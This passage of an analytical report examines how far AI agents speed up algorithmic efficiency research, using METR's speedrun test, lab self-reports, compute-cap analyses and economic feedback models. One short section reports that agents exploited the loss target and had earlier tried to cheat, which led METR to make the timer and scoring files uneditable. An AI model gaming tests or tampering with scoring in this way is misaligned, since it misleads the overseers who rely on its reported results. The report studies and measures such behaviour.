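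In July METR (2026) ran its own test, which compared the cost of progress by people and by agents. To help estimate the human cost, two prolific contributors judged that six of their records, worth 9.8 per cent in total, had taken them 142 hours, or about 14 hours for each one per cent. METR also had an AI model read the code of every record and estimate the effort behind it. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled the model's estimates up. Its final estimate was 16 hours for each one per cent since early 2025, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. On the same basis, all 82 records took about 1,650 hours, which would cost about $250,000.

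These prices are rough and probably too low. They leave out the research behind borrowed ideas and most of the time that contributors spend thinking between records. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent around 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussion.

METR then started six AI models from record 78, which has a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on chips, with 32 H100s available for experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR ran the training at least 40 times for each claimed improvement.

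The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared in these repeats. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster. Based on METR's price, people would have made training about 4 per cent faster for the same $10,000.

To compare models, METR uses what it calls the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it the person is. The result depends heavily on the assumed price of human work:

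| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 in the bottom row is more than METR spent on any run. The other models with real gains had horizons of $600 or more at the middle price.

The contest's maintainer told METR he would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but these made up only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The idea he liked best came from GPT-5.5, which identified slow data loading from its own logs and rewrote that part of the program. He described most of the other changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of the same few settings.

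Some of the rejected changes exploited the loss target. One agent stopped training the moment the loss first reached the required value, which saves time in the contest but would not help anyone train a better model. Agents had also tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test, so METR moved the timer and the scoring into files that the agents couldn't edit.

The agents might have done better under different conditions. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would waste fewer experiments, though it doubts this would raise the final gain much. The starting point already contained some AI-generated improvements, which left less for the agents to find. METR also tested the agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them.

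Newer models could do better. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a test of problem-solving in unfamiliar game-like worlds, Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 per cent. Progress like that could make METR's result out of date within months, but nobody has published a repeat of METR's test with the newer models.

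If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, Opus 4.8's gain of 1.5 per cent amounts to about five days of progress. A second run would not yield another 1.5 per cent. If every run did, a laboratory could get a year's progress for less than a million dollars.

### Why early gains run out

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR describe the obstacle with a metaphor. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can only reach the low branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every apple. The share of apples still on the tree is

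$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here λ is the share of apples the robot can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples per dollar. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

The table below gives an example with invented numbers. Agents can reach 30 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as quickly per dollar as people do. One unit of budget is enough for people alone to pick about a tenth of the apples.

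| Budget | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 26% | 29% |
| 6 | 45% | 30% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% |

By the third row, agents have picked almost everything they can reach and people are far ahead, though the first row alone would suggest that agents had doubled the speed of research. Agents and people are level at a budget of about 3.4, the expenditure horizon in this example. RE-Bench showed the same pattern, with agents ahead after two hours and people ahead after 32 hours.

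The cheapest plan is therefore to spend on agents first and switch to people when the agents' returns fall to the human level. Each hour of human work then brings the same proportional gain as before, so the agents give research a one-time jump but don't change its later pace. In most other models of AI-assisted research, better AI raises the pace permanently.

If the leader's agents give it a one-time jump that the follower does not get, the gap widens at once. Copying then closes most of the extra distance within a year if δ = 1. Only a lasting rise in the leader's speed changes the level at which the gap settles.

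Each stronger model can find improvements that earlier models could not, so repeated jumps can add up to a lasting rise in speed. If new models come often enough, the rise looks smooth. Its size depends on how large the jumps are. If four new models a year each added a gain of 1.5 per cent, they would speed up threefold yearly growth by only about a twentieth. Cunningham and Shetty think the jumps may be larger. In one place they estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by about a week of professional work, and in another by about a month. At METR's rate, Opus 4.8's gain in the speedrun equals 24 hours of work, or three working days.

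The model may understate how useful agents are, because it ignores the help they give to people and assumes that a human discovery never creates new improvements that agents could find. A new network design, for example, usually needs a lot of routine tuning, which agents could do. Cunningham and Shetty also leave out the scarcity of chips for experiments, which would make agents less useful. They suspect that agents will find pre-training especially hard to improve, because it takes long and expensive runs to learn whether a change works at scale.

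### Savings in real systems, and what a cap would count

Laboratories have reported several efficiency gains from using AI agents on their own systems. The best known come from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. In 2025 it found a better way to split up a matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. The operation ran 23 per cent faster and training took 1 per cent less time, which suggests that the operation had accounted for about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to its machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

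A year later, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and supervised the training of a speculator, a small model that speeds up a larger one by guessing its next words. OpenAI said the resulting improvements made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient. This reduces the compute needed to run a model, but not the compute needed to train one.

Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment from outside the laboratories, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran in March 2026. His program, autoresearch, let an agent edit the code that trains a small language model and test each change in a run of about five minutes on one chip. In two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had tuned the training code by hand and missed these changes. Most of the ones he describes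 are small adjustments to constants, and one kind only altered the random starting point. The gain was much larger than in METR's test, perhaps because dozens of contributors had already optimized the speedrun code that METR used.

TTT-Discover, a method by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, keeps training a model while it works on a problem. In January 2026 it made one of the calculations in AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shape of proteins, over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the problem called the result legitimate and similar to the best human solutions, but better executed.

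Many of these gains would not help a developer under a cap, because the cap counts FLOP and these gains only make the same operations run faster. AlphaEvolve's faster multiplication saves Google chip-hours, and GPT-5.5's quicker data loading saves time in the speedrun, but neither reduces the FLOP used in training. Opus 4.8's best idea, a rearranged schedule that reaches the target in about 60 fewer steps, does reduce FLOP and would help under a cap.

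This difference appears to be large for the speedrun's model. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that the time to train it on fixed hardware has fallen about 707-fold since 2019, including gains from running the chips faster. Measured in FLOP, efficiency has grown only about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, or about 27 to 41 times over seven years. Faster programs still help a leader under a cap by leaving more chip time for experiments, but they do not themselves widen the efficiency gap.

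### The share of research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish a measure of how much of its research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the company used internal records such as Slack messages to rate its research and development on a scale that Epoch AI designed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

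Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by this measure in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous.

Claude leads 26 per cent of the work, but that share doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the work Claude leads took no human time and nothing else changed, the company's staff would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. People still have to supervise that work, which lowers the figure, but Claude also helps with most of the rest, which raises it. The index does not show whether Claude leads the work that produces better algorithms or the routine engineering around it.

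Anthropic reported that same month that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, even though its engineers merge eight times as much code and its researchers think they produce about four times as much. This finding is the most useful evidence from any laboratory because it concerns results.

In an early-September post about its efforts to automate research, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern" (mentioned in Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, 2026). It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and decide what to study. Help Net Security noted that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's own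 results on real research tasks as flat, although the company's models improved on many benchmarks over the same period.

Open-ended research, where nobody supplies a score, is harder for agents. Anthropic says Claude still falls well short of people at judging which goals are worth pursuing in research and engineering. Even in the company's safety project, people defined success before the agents started.

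### Is the public record of discoveries speeding up?

If AI systems had greatly accelerated efficiency research, the effect might show in public contests with years of recorded progress. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collects seven such series. Besides the speedrun, they include a similar image-recognition contest, a prize for compressing text, two measures of progress on a standard kind of planning problem, the playing strength of the chess engine Stockfish, and the best known bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices. None shows a clear change of pace up to August 2026. Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. However, some of the series are too sparse to show a change of pace, and the data on one of the planning measures end in 2025.

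METR found a very different pattern in computer security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026, and 15 of the 36 carry a mark of AI involvement. So AI can raise the rate of discovery quickly in some fields. METR suggests the difference may arise because people spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, or because the problems suit AI better.

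AI research may also be speeding up without outsiders seeing it. Labs have little reason to publish their best methods, and METR considers it quite plausible that they are finding efficiency gains at a rising rate and not disclosing them. Anthropic limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with developing leading models, so outsiders who enter public contests may have weaker AI assistance than Anthropic's own staff.

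Improvements in new models are only indirect evidence of how much AI systems speed up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But people invented those models, and training them also uses more compute, so we can't infer from faster-rising scores how much AI systems contributed to the research.

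The estimated size of any recent acceleration also depends on which model release is taken as its start. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Mythos Preview, discusses Anthropic's analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The slope of the trend rises 1.86-fold if the change is placed at the release of Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The larger estimate is based on little more than a single new model after the change.

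### A range for the present speed-up

AI probably makes efficiency research at the best-equipped laboratories about 1.05 to 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. The low end is right if agents working alone add only small one-time gains, as in the speedrun, and their help to researchers barely shortens the time needed to find a new algorithm. The unchanged pace of the public series supports this end, as does AlphaEvolve's saving of only 1 per cent in training time. The high end is right if coding agents double what a researcher achieves, as Kwa argues, and nearly all of that gain translates into faster algorithmic progress. Anthropic's report that it has seen no sustained doubling makes a speed-up much above 2 unlikely, at least at Anthropic up to September 2026.

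AI systems seem most likely to speed up efficiency research by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, because they have clearly made coding and routine experiments faster, and these take up much of a researcher's time. Nobody has measured the speedup directly. In a METR note on how AI could accelerate its own development, Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the field. They want laboratories to publish more data on it.

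In the earlier example, the leader improves tenfold a year and the follower copies at δ = 1. Their efficiency gap grows from about 3 to 32 if AI doubles the leader's speed alone. If AI speeds up only the leader by a factor of 1.05, the low end of the range, the gap settles at about 3.5. At the high end, a factor of 1.3, it settles at about 6.

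## How far can research go when every training run is capped?

AI systems can write code and propose new training methods without using any of the compute that a cap counts. But testing a method requires training a model with it, and a cap limits the size of that run. If small runs are enough to find better algorithms, a leading developer can put thousands of automated researchers to work under a cap, but if finding them takes very large runs, those researchers would soon have no useful experiments left to run.

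### Why a new method needs testing

Because nobody can reliably work out on paper how much compute a new design will save, researchers train two models that differ only in that design and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 50,000 training steps and the new one needs 25,000, and each step uses the same amount of compute, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

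Comparing two methods fairly takes more than two runs, because each works well only with the right settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper from MIT, compared two ways of adjusting a model's parameters, the older SGD and the newer AdamW, in a tiny Transformer. SGD did very badly when it processed more than 128 samples between adjustments. With 64 samples and settings from an earlier paper, AdamW was only 1.87 times as efficient as SGD. Anyone who had tested only the larger sample counts would have greatly overestimated AdamW's advantage.

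Researchers also have to test improvements together. The MIT team removed four later improvements from a modern Transformer. The gains measured for each one separately multiply to 3.43, but the model with all four was only 1.33 times as efficient as the model without them.

Laboratories test ideas in stages, as Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described in a 2025 podcast quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). Researchers screen many ideas in small runs, try the promising ones at medium scale, and take the best into larger experiments before they settle the recipe for the final model. Dean hoped that automated search would make this process 100 times faster. The tests take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs.

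### Why some gains grow with scale

Some methods help more as training runs get larger. The main example is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The MIT team estimates that this advantage reaches 352-fold in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size the team uses to represent 2023.

Another example is the rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. From 2020, laboratories followed Kaplan scaling, which made models too large for the amount of text they learned from. The better rule, Chinchilla scaling, came only in 2022, and the MIT team puts its gain at 3.7-fold for the same 2023 run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post whose writer claims no expertise in the subject, suggests that the correction came late because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it took a series of very large runs.

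These two changes account for most of the difference between small and large runs. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team could account for less than a hundredth of that gain in small models. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the changes it tested together gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM. The team then included other papers' estimates of the gains from better data (3-fold), better ways of splitting text into fragments (1.6-fold) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each fragment (2-fold). The total is about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year.

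At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the total gain is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same research as finding growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models.

The small-scale figure comes mostly from measurements and the large-scale one from extrapolation. The MIT team points out that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as Transformers, so LSTMs might do better than the extrapolation implies. In an appendix to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues had fitted statistical models that allowed a method's advantage to grow with scale, and judged the effect negligible. They used published results from many different models, though, whereas the MIT team trained both designs under controlled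 conditions.

If the MIT team is right, part of what looks like algorithmic progress would stop under a cap even if researchers kept working as before. The team's example is a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that developers train with more and more compute, without changing the method. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year, but measured against an ordinary Transformer, it stays at twice the Transformer's. If a cap stopped the training runs from growing, efficiency measured against the LSTM would stop growing too.

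If training efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than eleven years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. At threefold growth, it would take about four. The blog post's guess for improvements to the core training method since 2018, excluding the Transformer, is lower, at about 30 per cent a year. Neither the 1.5-fold nor the 30 per cent rate includes gains from post-training, which may not need large runs.

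### Which experiments would a cap rule out?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it took to discover 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, added up the compute used to train all the models in that paper, and recorded the speed of the hardware. Barnett works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty.

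Many of the totals are tiny by today's standards. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100 chips could now do in a little over an hour at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. FlashAttention, which speeds up the Transformer's main calculation by moving less data between a chip's memories, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would take the same chips less than a day.

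Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under various limits. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His test is stricter than a cap on each training run because it applies the limit to all of a paper's experiments combined. The MIRI draft leaves runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted, so its compute thresholds would not have affected the half that passed his test, but its separate ban on algorithm research would have.

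On the other hand, counting innovations makes a cap look weaker than it is. Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP to develop because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, and researchers can check them in a few steps. These nine pass any limit on operations, so they may make up half of the innovations that passed the GPT-2 limit. Most of them save chip time rather than FLOP, so they don't raise algorithmic efficiency as a cap would count it. Without the nine, the share that passed could be as low as a third. Barnett also weights all innovations equally, although the Transformer matters far more than a slightly better way of keeping numbers in range.

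Leaving out the nine, the compute behind each innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed rose 2.14-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Even then, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run might allow most of the work. A paper that split 10²⁴ FLOP equally among 20 experiments would use 5 × 10²² FLOP for each, which is far below the cap but high enough to need approval under the MIRI draft.

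The growth may also reflect how much compute researchers had more than how much they needed. Barnett found that papers with more powerful hardware used more operations, as one would expect if people run larger experiments whenever they can. Researchers under a cap would stop unpromising runs earlier and look for methods that need less compute to develop.

Most of the study's other limitations have the opposite effect and tend to make its compute figures too low. Papers rarely report failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successful ones. Barnett did not count later papers that confirmed a method at larger scale, or the earlier work the method built on. He had no data on methods that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and he left out post-training. His figures are therefore a minimum for the compute researchers used, but careful researchers might have needed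 less.

### Can small runs find methods that pay off in large ones?

Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, distinguish compute-independent algorithmic advances, which help about equally at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help a lot in large training runs but help little or even do harm in small ones. From published results, they estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold from the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, and they class both as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples have smaller gains, such as 1.7-fold for rotary encoding, a way of representing each word's position in a text.

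They also trained small language models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain of each method. A number below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
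| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their division, but the evidence is weak. The compute-dependent methods did less harm in the larger model, but they never beat the baseline. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half, so it was not "about equal at every scale". The result for sparse attention in the larger model is also puzzling, because its reported gain is below 1 even though its lowest loss was better than the baseline's after the same number of steps. Multi-query attention is a poor test case because it is meant to make a trained model run faster. In the original paper, it made generating text about twelve times as fast.

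Critics of an earlier version of the paper objected that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though these methods help most at large scale. Barnett's figure for the Transformer is consistent with this. Sanderson and colleagues now accept that researchers may often find compute-dependent advances in small experiments, and say that their classification concerns the scale at which the benefits become fully clear.

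If a gain grows with scale at a steady rate, researchers can find it by measuring it in runs of several small sizes and extrapolating. OpenAI reported that it had predicted parts of GPT-4's performance from runs that used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A thousandth of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap is 10²¹ FLOP, which the MIRI draft would allow without approval.

Extrapolation from small runs can fail, as the delay over Chinchilla scaling shows. The MIT team warns that some methods may look worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones, so researchers who screen ideas at small scale would discard them. Such methods could matter a lot, because the team found that most progress comes from rare design changes. Small runs are probably enough for most improvements, but possibly not for the rare ones that bring the largest gains.

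Sanderson and colleagues add that methods that show their value in small runs are the easiest to find automatically. An AI system can test many of them at once, and a developer with more chips can test more. A cap would therefore push research towards the work that best suits automated researchers.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A laboratory with too little compute might still make progress if its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep raising its research effort by adding researchers alone. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have too few experiments to work with. At σ = 0, extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

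The table shows a laboratory's research effort if AI multiplies its research labour while its compute for experiments stays fixed. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important.

| σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used the fact that the price of compute fell a great deal relative to wages. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should respond by using much more compute for each employee. In their first model,

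$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. σ is the slope of the line through the data. Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

Their second model assumes that the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. Compute became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. With this input, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so in this model extra labour adds almost nothing without more large experiments.

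Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ if compute is the input | σ if large experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The estimates in the right-hand column are all close to zero or negative. Most of those on the left are well above 1, but with different compute prices the estimate falls to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements. Whitfill and Wu call all these results qualitatively similar, though that description doesn't fit the 0.89 estimate well.

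The consistency of the right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of large experiments that a company can run then never changes, so the data cannot show how companies adjust that number when prices change. The second estimate therefore depends only on changes in the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed. The estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its development compute on final runs implies that its ratio in 2024 was about nine, not a third.

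The other data are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu compiled some of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They have only 27 observations, from four companies. In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive because of the quality of the data and because nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments, the point on which the two models differ. The best test would be for a laboratory to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and using AI labour would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still for a laboratory to ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

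### What this does to the gap

If labour can replace compute, automated researchers keep most of their value under a cap, and the leader's research can go on speeding up as its models improve. A cap that limits only the size of each run would also help the leader in the second model, where progress depends on research compute divided by the size of the largest training runs. If a cap cuts those runs from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same research compute is enough for 100 times as many full-size experiments. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 of them a year. Research labour would then be the constraint, and a leader could use up to 100 times as much of it before experiments ran short again. This assumes that the leader only wants methods that work at the permitted size, which is reasonable while nobody may train anything larger.

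Unlike a cap on each training run, a yearly compute budget or a limit on chips would reduce the number of experiments as well as their size. If labour cannot replace experiments, the leader's AI researchers would then have little to do. How much the same rule would hurt a follower depends on how many chips each developer starts with.

Any of these caps would also slow the leader and its followers, because they would lose the gains that grow with the size of training runs. Suppose growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year for both developers. On a logarithmic scale, this cuts their research speed to 44 per cent of its previous level. In the earlier example with v = 1, a = 0.5 and δ = 1, the efficiency gap then settles at about 1.7 instead of 3, and the calendar lag stays at six months.

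If AI researchers then double the leader's speed and leave the follower's unchanged, the efficiency gap settles at about 4.6 and the lag at nine months. Without the slowdown, the same doubling produced a gap of 32 and the same nine-month lag, so the slowdown makes the gap much smaller but does not help the follower catch up any sooner. If the leader's AI researchers have no experiments to work with, its speed does not double, and the gap stays at 1.7 with a lag of six months.

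## Would the feedback sustain itself with training compute frozen?

The widening-lead argument relies on a feedback loop in which better algorithms make better models, which then find better algorithms. This loop already exists, since developers use AI in their research every day, but it may be too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up while staff, chips and the size of training runs stay fixed. For a leader's gap to compound, the feedback must be even stronger, because k must also exceed the copying rate δ.

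### Research that gets harder

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, start from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Economists often write it as

$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its yearly increase, and L is research labour. The exponent λ is the percentage by which Ȧ rises when L rises by one per cent. It is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The other exponent, 1 − β, is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, written ε_{Ȧ,A}. Past discoveries can raise it by helping with later ones, but they also lower it by using up the easy ideas.

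Suppose this elasticity is 0.5 and efficiency has risen 100-fold. The yearly improvement is then ten times as large as before, but it adds to a level that is 100 times as high, so the growth rate is a tenth of what it was. At an elasticity of exactly 1, efficiency would keep growing at the same rate, and above 1, growth would speed up. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth has needed more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the condition fails if people do all the research.

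### What the model adds

Cunningham and colleagues then let AI systems contribute. This takes two more elasticities. The first, ε_{C,A}, is the percentage by which a model's capability C rises when efficiency rises by one per cent and training compute stays fixed. The other, ε_{Ȧ,C}, is the percentage by which yearly progress rises when models become one per cent more capable. Multiplied together, they measure how strongly a gain in efficiency feeds back through better models. Acceleration sustains itself if

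$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

If the first term is 0.5, as before, and the feedback through better models adds 0.4, the sum is 0.9 and progress still slows down. After a 100-fold gain, the growth rate has fallen by about a third, compared with nine tenths without that feedback. If the models add 0.6 instead, the sum is 1.1 and the growth rate after the same gain is about 1.6 times its starting value.

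In this model, even a laboratory staffed entirely by AI could slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than its researchers improved. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experiment compute and inference compute into one index of research effort, R. They can then rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

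$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the return to research. It equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, but only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues use Ho's 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume research effort triples too, because staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two rates are equal, so the return is 1.

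They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more ECI points, which makes ε_{C,A} about 6.5 on their scale. They assume that a given improvement in algorithms raises the score as much as an equal increase in compute would.

The remaining term, ε_{R,C}, is the gain in research effort from a more capable model. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

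The estimate of the productivity gain so far comes from comparing two dates. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, and studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two releases, Anthropic staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well short of 15 per cent.

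The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and staff time is only part of research effort. If the true gain was twofold, the average is about 4 per cent a point. But the current return may be higher than the average, because Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the return on those was about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

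The threshold is just as uncertain. The table shows how it changes with the growth rate of efficiency, assuming research effort still grows threefold a year.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42% |
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

All of these growth rates appear in published estimates. With Ho's newer guess of tenfold growth, a gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this figure out because they do not know how much money it represents. In their METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

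The loop looks weaker under another of the paper's formulas. If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, ε_{R,C} equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor γ, which measures how far a better model can stand in for more copies of the old one. Estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, but they are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. No laboratory publishes this share.

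### Which routes a cap would close

So far only algorithms improve. In practice better models also bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues add these loops in a fuller condition:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,(\varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}) + \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}\,\varepsilon_{Y,C}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}}\,(\varepsilon_{\dot{A},E}+\varepsilon_{\dot{A},K}) > 1$$

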